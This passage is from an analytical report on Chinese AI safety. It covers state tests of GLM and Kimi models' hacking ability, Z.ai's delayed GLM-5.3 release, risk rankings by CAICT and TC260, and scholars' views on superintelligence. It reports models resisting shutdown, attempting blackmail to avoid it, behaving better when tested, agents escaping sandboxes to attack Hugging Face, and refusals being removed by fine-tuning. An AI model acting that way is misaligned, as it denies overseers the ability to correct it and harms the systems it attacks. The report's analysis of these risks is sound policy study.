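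The comparison with American models also needs care, because CAISI tested the safeguards of those models with their companies' filters running, but tested GLM-5.2 without whatever filters Z.ai runs on its own service. CAISI warns that Z.ai's service might have given different results. The comparison is therefore unfair to Z.ai's chatbot service, though it is a fair test of the weights Z.ai publishes, because people who download the model don't get the filters either. CAISI adds that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, so a determined person could do at least as much as the tests show.

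CAISI is part of a government that sees China as its main rival in AI, but it describes its methods in detail and reports some favorable results, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also found the model less capable than Z.ai had claimed, and an agency that only wanted to make Chinese AI look frightening would probably not have said so.

In July CAISI joined the UK's AI Security Institute to test Moonshot's Kimi K3, and they published their results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights within the next few days. The main test was a simulated attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

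On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished in six and seven. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and was never able to run any code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The best models managed this for about half of the 41 flaws. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

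The two institutes infer that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. The simulated company had no staff defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that the attack could be completed. A real target would usually be harder. But an attacker can copy a free model and try thousands of targets, so the attacks could do considerable harm even if few succeeded.

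These tests cover misuse but not whether any of the models would resist its own developers. Concordia AI's risk monitor covers both. In August 2026, Concordia reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from a change in method, since Concordia had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier. The direction of the change is consistent with what the American and British testers found.

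### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai's reason was that the model had become unexpectedly good at hacking. The table combines figures that Baptista and Chen reported with those in the model card, as given in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). All the figures come from Z.ai. Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model that only approved organizations can use.

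| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks finished in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks finished in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. Its score for exploiting them had more than doubled in two months. Z.ai achieved this by further training GLM-5.2's base model on longer and more varied tasks. A safety assessment of GLM-5.2 would therefore have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3.

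In the model card, Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. "Emergent" is not quite accurate, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. Z.ai was presumably surprised only by how much the model improved.

The announcement was also good advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release immediately suggests to customers that it is powerful. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an open challenger to Mythos, and another Chinese firm, 360, had claimed in June that its system matched Mythos. But advertising doesn't explain the delay very well, since Z.ai could have published the same scores and released the weights on the same day.

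Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It gave selected security partners access first, and said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It also promised to audit open-source software and help its developers with defence.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had spent the time on safety assessments and strengthening the model's defences. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face lists Z.ai's own licence, which requires some businesses that offer the model as a service to pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a certain level. This review may catch a careless hosting company, but criminals can ignore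 the requirement.

**Z.ai can't recall a model's weights once it has published them**, and most of its safeguards don't come with them. On its own service, Z.ai can block a request, monitor what the model does, close the account, improve the filter or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own computers, without the filter or the monitoring. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but that person can weaken them with further training.

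Axios reports that when Z.ai announced the delay, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The plan to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users is therefore hard to understand. It could work on Z.ai's own service, but it couldn't restrict anyone who had a copy of the model, unless Z.ai had removed those functions from the public version. The model card suggests that it hadn't, because the scores published with the weights match those of 14 August. Z.ai may not have repeated the tests. If it did, the two weeks of extra work made the model more likely to refuse requests but didn't reduce its ability to carry out attacks.

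*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested the public version and found that it had strong cyber abilities and that people could weaken its refusals while keeping most of its usefulness. Anthropic is a competitor and keeps its own weights private.

The best argument for the delay is that it let Z.ai's partners use GLM-5.3 to look for software flaws before attackers had it. The company says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. But someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it, which often takes much longer than two weeks.

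There is also a serious argument for releasing the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had made them refuse to help. Small security teams and volunteer programmers may never get access to Mythos, and Z.ai argues that they shouldn't have to depend on a few closed companies. This argument is strongest when defenders lack tools and can quickly fix the flaws they find. It is weaker for old hospital and factory equipment that nobody updates, where a better tool helps attackers much more than defenders. KIberblick describes the hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 as a brutal hurdle, which keeps out bored teenagers but not a well-funded gang or a foreign intelligence service.

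Z.ai named no assessment result that would have made it wait longer or keep the model closed. It announced roughly when it would publish the weights before it had finished assessing them, so it evidently expected the assessment to support release. The delay was still a change in behaviour, because two months earlier the company had released GLM-5.2 without publishing any cyber results.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

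Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks and cybersecurity from the text and simulated tasks it used to train the model. Moonshot kept the general programming training and planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November.

This suits an open-weight model better than refusals do. A model that refuses to use an ability still has it, and the owner of a copy may be able to unlock it. If the model never learned the skill, the owner has to teach it, which takes data, money and expertise. Misuse is still possible, but it is harder for people who run their own copies, whom filters on Moonshot's servers can't reach.

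The precautions had a modest measured effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without them scored 90.5 percent. The comparison is sensible because the two models differ mainly in the precautions, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. K3.1 Pro also still did better than its predecessor, which had already completed a simulated attack on a company network. One likely reason is that hacking is largely programming, so the understanding of code that companies want in their models also helps those models work out how to break it.

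Moonshot says that open weights help organizations inspect and secure their own software, particularly old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at finding flaws is also less useful for this defensive work.

Moonshot may have been thinking about the government as well as hackers. About a week before the announcement, China proposed rules that would ban the export of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict the export of tools that use AI to find software flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then, so it wasn't reacting to the published draft, though it may have expected the rules. A company that publishes its weights worldwide has an interest in showing that its model isn't the kind of technology the rules are meant to stop.

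Moonshot also stated a general aim not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is closer to a threshold than anything Z.ai announced in August, since it describes a model that the company would not publish. But the limit depends on what rival models can do, not on how much harm the model could cause. Whenever an American company releases a model that is better at hacking to a few approved customers, the frontier moves, and Moonshot could release a more dangerous model to everyone than before and still meet this aim.

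## How do state think tanks and standards bodies rank the risk of losing control of AI?

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, accepts that people could lose control of AGI, but in November 2025 it ranked that danger below data leaks from chatbots. TC260, the standards committee, put loss of control at the end of a list of ethical problems in 2024, but has since made preventing it one of its five governing principles. The two bodies are closer than this suggests, because 失控 ("loss of control") can mean a machine that seizes power or a software agent that deletes the wrong files, and most of the new official rules are about agents.

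### CAICT's ranking

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. It proposed ranking risks by three variables: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, summarizes the result:

| Priority | Type of risk | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already appear in current systems (no examples given) | Severe and likely |
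| Medium | Data leaks from chatbot services in certain industries | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-aware AGI and loss of control | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology |
| Low | Uses of AI that are still at the proof-of-concept stage, or risks with a limited reach | Little threat so far |

This improves on the method CAICT and Alibaba Cloud used in 2024, which had no category for severe but unlikely dangers. CAICT also says loss of control needs long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

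CAICT's report splits "frontier risks" into two kinds, "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. The first presumably means that a model resists its developers' attempts to correct it. Such resistance is the central worry in the standard argument for existential risk, and it doesn't require consciousness. As evidence of self-awareness, CAICT cites a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language, but this is weak evidence because computers routinely exchange data in forms people can't read. The ranking still groups loss of control with self-awareness, as CAICT and the Tencent Research Institute did in their 2017 book.

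Concordia AI was surprised that the report left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. The subject was evidently not forbidden, since three days later the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

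Another state-linked body was much more alarmed that month. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organizes, warned that AI could threaten "even human survival". The committee's report proposed emergency procedures, run through the United Nations, for suspending dangerous experiments and halting use of a model. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety, so the report is better evidence of the experts' views than of their hosts' views.

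### Does a low likelihood justify a low priority?

People usually compare risks by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. Suppose that a leak of a million customer records is almost certain every year, and that the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone is one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the second risk amounts to 8,000 deaths a year on average. CAICT's ranking would still give the leak higher priority, which few people would agree with. A low likelihood alone therefore does not justify a low priority when the harm is extreme.

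CAICT could reply that the one-in-a-million figure is made up, since there are no past AGI disasters to base it on. A planner who multiplies invented probabilities by billions of deaths can justify spending almost anything. Expert guesses also differ enormously. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

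This reply also counts against CAICT's own method, which needs an estimate of likelihood too. Two months later, in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Research Report"), CAICT conceded that it is hard to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons. It is presumably no easier for AGI.

The words "near-term" also matter, because a small yearly risk adds up over time. A disaster with a 1 percent chance each year has about an 18 percent chance of happening within 20 years, but a ranking that covers only the next few years would keep placing it near the bottom.

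CAICT's third variable, maturity, makes this worse. Immature technology lowers AGI's score twice, because it is also one of the main reasons a disaster is unlikely soon. A better argument for including maturity is that nobody can write a detailed rule for a machine whose design is unknown. A regulator may do more good this year by fixing data leaks, even if they matter much less, because it knows how to fix them.

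That is the strongest defence of the ranking, but it works only if there is enough time later. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, and in spring 2026 it was still unclear whether or when one would appear, according to *AI Safety in China*. If a remedy takes five years to prepare, a government has to begin at least five years before the danger arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

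Some preparations also don't require knowing what AGI will look like. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published a week after CAICT's report, proposes measures that governments could take now. It treats loss of control as a matter of degree and suggests restricting where people use an AI system, what tools it has and what it may do without permission. These limits are fairly cheap and would also prevent ordinary accidents. CAICT's ranking is thus a reasonable guide to which rules officials should write first. It is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on research, which may need many years to produce anything useful.

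The rank also depends on what 失控 (loss of control) means. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It identified two senses: a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. CAICT's medium-low rank applies to AGI, but faulty agents already fit the first sense, so CAICT could have given that kind of loss of control a high priority without changing its method.

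### From industry's problems to the distant future

CAICT's report of January 2026 put the risks in a similar order. Its account of the problems facing industry drew on the think tank's *AI Risk Governance Report* of December 2024. The new report describes, with apparent approval, a shift in governance around the world from broad risks towards specific ones that hold back the use of AI. According to ChinAI, its four authors were affiliated with CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT thanked Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for their help.

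Even so, CAICT gives more evidence about loss of control here than one might expect from its ranking. It cites three findings from tests of advanced models:

- **Refusing to shut down.** OpenAI's o3 avoided being switched off in 7 of 100 tests, even though the testers had told it to allow this.
- **Blackmail.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail someone to prevent its own shutdown in 84 percent of the runs of one scenario.
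- **Behaving well for the examiner.** Some models acted more safely when they seemed to recognize that they were in a test.

These findings are relevant to the standard argument because they are small examples of a system that resists correction or hides how it would behave. The third also means that the first two may be underestimates. None of them shows that a model could escape control outside a laboratory, and Anthropic deliberately built the blackmail scenario so that Claude had few other options.

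CAICT takes the problem seriously enough to describe several ways to study it. Testers can obscure whether a model is in training, being tested or in real use, so that it can't behave well only during tests. They can disguise a test of dangerous abilities as an ordinary task. They can also compare the reasoning a model writes out before it answers with what the model does.

Most of the practical advice covers matters such as permissions, watermarks and software flaws rather than loss of control, with separate chapters for banks, hospitals, transport, energy and telecommunications. CAICT's outlook for the short and medium term discusses the authenticity of content, explainable decisions, company management and testing by industry. It discusses AI that surpasses human intelligence or becomes self-aware only as a matter for the distant future. CAICT says it is very uncertain whether such a system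 would act in line with humanity's core interests. In response, it proposes research into safety by design, a larger role for the public and more international cooperation.

CAICT also admits that its understanding of AI safety is limited, because it can analyse only present technology and risks that have already appeared. This limitation is a reason not to read too much into the word "low" in its ranking.

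### What CAICT has tested

In July 2025 CAICT released an assessment of 15 open-weight models that write code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four were Z.ai's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

The testers gave the models three kinds of task. When asked to write code from a description in words, the models gave people without expertise working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When the testers used advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted in 53.7 percent of cases. They also made mistakes when explaining code in words, but CAICT thought this was harder to misuse.

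An overall rating of "medium" seems generous for models that gave novices working attack code in about a third of attempts. The tests also measured the models with their refusals intact, but people who download open-weight models can weaken those refusals.

These tests and other findings in the November 2025 report fit CAICT's ranking because they cover present, measurable dangers. CAICT and Ant Group, the financial technology company, found that 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. Researchers at Peking University found that an ordinary phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping. Such endless reasoning is a failure of control in the everyday sense, but it has little to do with an AI seeking power.

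CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, which limits their use. A company choosing between two versions of Qwen can't tell which is safer, and the developer of a high-risk model faces no public embarrassment. CAICT may withhold the names to keep companies cooperating, since they take part voluntarily and a developer who expects a bad result can stay away. In the 2026 round, companies were to register their models, have them tested in June and July, and receive certificates, and CAICT would publicize the results.

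CAICT had begun with broader ambitions. The first version of its AI Safety Benchmark, from April 2024, included items on a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", as ChinAI translates them. In 2025 the published results covered only invented facts and the safety of coding models. Then, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0, which added a group of tests for frontier safety:

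1. whether a model is aware of itself;
2. whether it deceives people;
3. whether people could lose control of it;
4. whether it helps with misuse in dangerous fields.

Version 2.0 also covers agents and industries such as energy and finance. *AI Safety in China* called it the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far, but noted that the tests scheduled for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the list. The first results were for agents on personal devices. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. In April it was still unclear when CAICT would run and publish the full set of frontier tests.

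Results for two of the four, self-awareness and deception, will be hard to interpret. Self-awareness could mean that a model knows it is an AI being tested, which testers can measure, or that it is conscious, which has no accepted test. A low deception score could come from an honest model or from one that deceives well. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because CAICT's own evidence shows that models behave better when they notice they are being tested.

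### Three versions of the national framework

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has replaced it every September since. The internet regulator guides TC260, while the industry ministry guides CAICT, so the framework offers a view partly independent of CAICT's. But the two bodies overlap. When TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, Wei Kai of CAICT became a vice-chair under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab.

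| Version | Loss of control | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A possible future danger, listed last | First general list of risks and remedies |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A governing principle | Risk grades; more on open models and jobs |
| 3.0, September 2026 | The same principle, with a warning about AI that improves itself | Agents, robots and real cases |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) describes a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take power from humans. This is close to the Western account, except that it again includes self-awareness. The framework lists this risk after discrimination and disruption of the social order, which suggests that the drafters thought it remote. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly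 describes it as an extreme scenario, in a document that served more as a "declaration" of goals.

Version 2.0 of the framework added a fifth principle, to ensure trustworthy application and prevent loss of control. In a commentary on the regulator's website, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab called the change a "major leap". According to China Daily, he said the main objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework protected national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. His laboratory works on these risks, so he had reason to emphasize them. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that the Party was as concerned as before with "information content risks".

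The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than earlier editions, stating that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. The committee says that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what they can foresee and control. In 2021, Liu, Gao and their co-authors described this self-improvement as a future possibility. TC260 now treats it as having begun, but doesn't predict that people will lose control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says that version 3.0 also discusses real cases of models that cheated in evaluations and refused to shut down.

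But the same document calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and says that development and security deserve equal weight, so TC260 might not slow AI down if the two conflicted.

TC260's first framework warned that AI could help people without expertise to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second explained that this might happen because models learn from a wide range of scientific texts and can look up more. It also used 失控 for this danger, meaning that knowledge of weapons might get out of control. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that worry American legislators. Its preface gives the most prominence to cyberattacks, which AI is making more automated, larger and more sophisticated. TC260 covered weapons more than a year before CAICT left them out of its November 2025 report.

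In 2024 TC260 was mainly concerned that a flaw in one model would pass to every product built on it. By 2025 DeepSeek and others had made capable open-weight models free to download, and the second framework paid more attention to people who might abuse them. The third framework contains a detailed scheme for managing agents, which OhmyNews compares to a personnel department. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve risky actions, and the operator should cancel the agent's credentials when it is no longer in use. The scheme suits a bank that runs its own agents, but it relies on registration, which a criminal using a downloaded model would avoid.

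OhmyNews also lists dangers that American documents leave out, including threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. Version 3.0 counts supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. Because the list is so long, the inclusion of loss of control is only weak evidence of its importance, though its place among the principles is stronger evidence.

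The framework grades an AI system by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it is used. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies this grading as one of the main additions in 2025. Version 3.0 has five grades and leaves detailed rules to each industry. Unlike CAICT's method, the grading doesn't require anyone to guess the probability of a disaster, so a very capable system that controls a power grid could receive a high grade before anything had gone wrong. It is less suited to a dangerous model still in its developer's laboratory, because nobody is using it yet.

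### Who wrote it, and does anyone have to obey?

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies that drafted the framework's third version, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre under the regulator. It adds that research institutes and companies took part, but doesn't name the companies. OhmyNews reports that 26 organizations participated. Without a breakdown of who argued for what, one can't attribute the framework's warning about self-improving AI to any of the companies.

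China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says that the Chinese government issued version 3.0, but the framework belongs to TC260, a standards committee, and companies aren't legally required to follow it. It gains influence later, when TC260 turns parts of it into national standards that regulators rely on. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to carry out version 1.0. It hadn't updated the plan for version 2.0 by the following April, five months before version 3.0 came out, so the framework is changing faster than the standards that would give it force.

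Agents are the exception. In May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final decision. China has also started drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the world's first.

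On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of their sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers test them) and attack real systems. Her description closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. An official can worry about such an attack without believing that AI could take over the world, but the remedies overlap, because a model that can't leave its sandbox is less dangerous regardless of its goals.

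The release of version 3.0 also had a diplomatic purpose. TC260 published it in Chinese and English shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to ETV Bharat, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it the day after its release, when reporters asked about American warnings. He said that safeguards should prevent AI from "getting out of control" and that the United Nations should have the main role in governing it. Diplomacy gives the government a reason to sound responsible abroad, but it doesn't explain the rules on agents, which cost Chinese companies money and will mostly affect people in China.

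### CnAISDA

The British and American governments test advanced models through their own institutes. Foreign officials wanted to know whom to talk to in China, and the answer was CnAISDA, which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit a group of prominent experts with building it and call its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

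CnAISDA's English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a loose translation of 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese name puts development before safety. "Network" is also more accurate than "association", because CnAISDA brings together existing institutions instead of replacing them. These include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT.

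This arrangement lets a foreign institute reach many of China's leading specialists through one body, but it also makes it hard for CnAISDA to take a clear position on AGI. CAICT gives loss of control a medium-low priority, while Zhou Bowen wants research to shift urgently towards safety. To write a statement both could sign, CnAISDA would probably have to leave out most of what they disagree about.

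CnAISDA's best-documented work so far is hosting meetings. In July 2025 it held an event on "AI technology progress and application" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which CAICT describes as a discussion of practical experience in governance. The British and American institutes, by contrast, published their joint test of Kimi K3 a year later. CnAISDA's individual members publish tests under their own names. CAICT has published assessments of coding models, and Shanghai AI Lab and two other institutions tested how well seven frontier models could carry out cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China*. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA's influence to depend on how it handles domestic problems and tensions between China and other countries. A network that does little testing of its own will find it harder to persuade people in China or abroad.

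## What do Chinese academics argue about superintelligence?

Chinese scholars who take superintelligence seriously disagree about how to respond to it. Zeng Yi wants developers to slow down while governments build an international system of tests and warnings. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University doubts that governments will agree on what the danger is. A group of philosophers at Fudan University doubts that people could contain a superintelligent machine and proposes a contract with it.

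### Zeng Yi's case for going slowly

Zeng leads an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to China Daily (2025). In the February 2026 interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, which China Daily excerpted, he calls AGI a tool but thinks superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and many thoughts that people couldn't follow.

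Zeng thus links superintelligence to consciousness, as Liu, Gao and their co-authors did in 2021, but his main argument doesn't depend on it:

1. A superintelligence's goals may not match human values exactly.
2. Its abilities could turn even a small mismatch into a catastrophe.
3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably not work on it.
4. The damage might be irreversible, so safety has to come before speed.

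Zeng is much less worried about privacy leaks and disinformation, which he thinks developers can deal with by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating a model and then upgrading it. CAICT ranked data leaks above loss of control because they are more likely, but Zeng cares more about whether people would get a second chance after something went wrong.

Zeng's long-term hope is that a superintelligence would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, instead of merely complying with a morality given to it. But people may not like the morality it develops. A machine that cared sincerely about all conscious beings might decide that humans shouldn't be in charge of the others. Testers would also struggle to tell real empathy from imitation. Zeng calls the idea an "ideal vision" and asks what would happen if superintelligence turned out "super-malevolent", so he evidently doesn't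 regard the problem as solved.

The main difficulty with going slowly is that a country that slows down alone may let a less careful rival finish first. Zeng recognizes this, and says that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but that making it safe for everybody would. He adds that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and he wants an effective international institution to coordinate them. In the excerpts, he doesn't say how much slower developers should go, what result would let them speed up again, or what one country should do if another didn't slow down. His case therefore depends heavily on whether that institution could work.

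### A United Nations system for dangerous AI

Zeng had helped to design such a system three months earlier, in the World Internet Conference report that warned of a threat to human survival. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, borrow heavily from the way governments handle other dangers:

| Task | Proposal | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Regular joint tests of leading models, with shared tools and published results | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
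| Warning | Sharing of information about new abilities and safety incidents, with reports across borders | The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| Emergency response | Suspending risky experiments and halting the use of a model | The World Health Organization's rules on epidemics |
| Rules | Safety standards that experts review at fixed intervals | The UN climate panel's repeated scientific assessments |

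A new platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate this work. It would set standards and have some oversight powers, and international conventions would gradually make its rules binding. Experts would discuss routine risks, and senior government leaders would deal with the gravest ones. Zeng and his co-authors want the UN at the centre partly because only a few countries take part in joint tests of advanced models. In the July 2026 test of Kimi K3, for example, two Western governments assessed a Chinese company's model.

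It is unclear who would make a powerful country obey international rules. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, the Fudan group's main report, that international bodies lack enforcement powers and effective sanctions, and that the products a convention covers may have changed several times before negotiators finish it. Zeng and colleagues concede much of this, noting that international rules take years to write while AI changes within months or even weeks, and that nobody can effectively verify what countries and companies promise. They propose starting with shared information and regular updates, and adding binding duties later. This is sensible, but it postpones enforcement, which is the hardest part.

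Some of their precedents are also less encouraging than they suggest. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of cooperation and transparency. But AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has pointed out that the convention has no legally binding way to verify compliance. AI models would be harder for inspectors to track than nuclear fuel rods, because anyone with enough storage can copy a model. An order to halt deployment would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It would work better on a system still in its developer's laboratory, if inspectors knew about it.

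Somebody in each country would also need the legal power to carry out such an order. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to be able to temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI systems. He cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence and calls for strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. Zhou thinks this "safety valve" should follow a comprehensive AI law, and he admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs such a law now.

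The conference report's contributors include two employees of CAICT and employees of Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. Some contributors only supplied comments, so the list is weak evidence that any of these companies would accept emergency powers over its own models.

### Who decides what the risk is?

Dong, who works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, begins *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) with Geoffrey Hinton's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Hinton warned that AI might surpass people and threaten their survival. Dong writes that scientists and policymakers from several countries "nodded gravely", but that such audiences go back to competing as soon as the panels end. She asks why even survival can't unite people if the threat is truly existential.

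Her answer starts from a difference between AI and older dangers. Experts can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon or the warming of the climate. Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something else. Governments and companies therefore have room to promote the definition that suits them:

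| Who | Preferred way to describe the issue | How it helps them, according to Dong |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existential risk from frontier models | American companies become both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it |
| Europe | Ethics and trustworthy AI | Europe can extend its experience of regulating data |
| China | AI safety as a global public good | It challenges Western dominance and supports a larger role for other countries |
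| OpenAI | Alignment with human goals | It draws attention to the company's research strengths |
| Anthropic | Constitutional AI | The company claims special expertise in it |

She says that professions do the same. Computer scientists warn of technical catastrophe, philosophers of moral hazards and economists of upheaval in the labour market. (She doesn't mention scholars of international security, who might be expected to see a struggle for power.)

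Dong concludes that people choose a story about risk and then look for technical threats that fit it, when they should start with the threats. Whoever turns their own definition into the scientific consensus gains influence over standards, markets and even the world order. Warnings are then part of the competition, so repeating them more loudly won't end it.

This argument explains why companies choose safety tests on which they score highly, and it applies to Chinese institutions too. For example, a think tank that sells certificates has a reason to stress risks it knows how to test.

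But a claim can be both useful to someone and true. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. If a superintelligent system would resist correction, it would do so regardless of which country had popularized the idea. Dong accepts this when she writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality" and calls for solid research, contingency plans and practical safeguards however people define the risk. She is right, and someone still has to find out which of the stories is true, but her reply is in tension with her statement that "defining the problem creates causality".

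Her comparison with older dangers also counts against her explanation. Governments can measure global warming and largely agree on its cause, yet they have struggled to cut emissions because each country would rather let others bear the cost. The same incentive could wreck cooperation on AI even if everyone defined the danger the same way. The definitions also don't follow national borders as neatly as she suggests. Zeng describes superintelligence in much the same terms as American researchers, even though he is not promoting an American company.

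Dong proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries test different systems of rules in practice and learn from one another. She thinks a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary. Her approach could work well for chatbots in schools, where a bad rule in one country does limited damage and others can avoid it. It is poorly suited to extinction risk, because one country's failed experiment could kill people everywhere and leave nobody to learn from it.

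She therefore disagrees with Zeng about the UN, although some of his system could survive her criticism. Governments can promise to report serious incidents without first agreeing on which risk is greatest. Zeng and his co-authors also want a common scale for grading risks, which would be much harder to negotiate because the grades would determine whose products faced the strictest rules.

### The Fudan group and the limits of control

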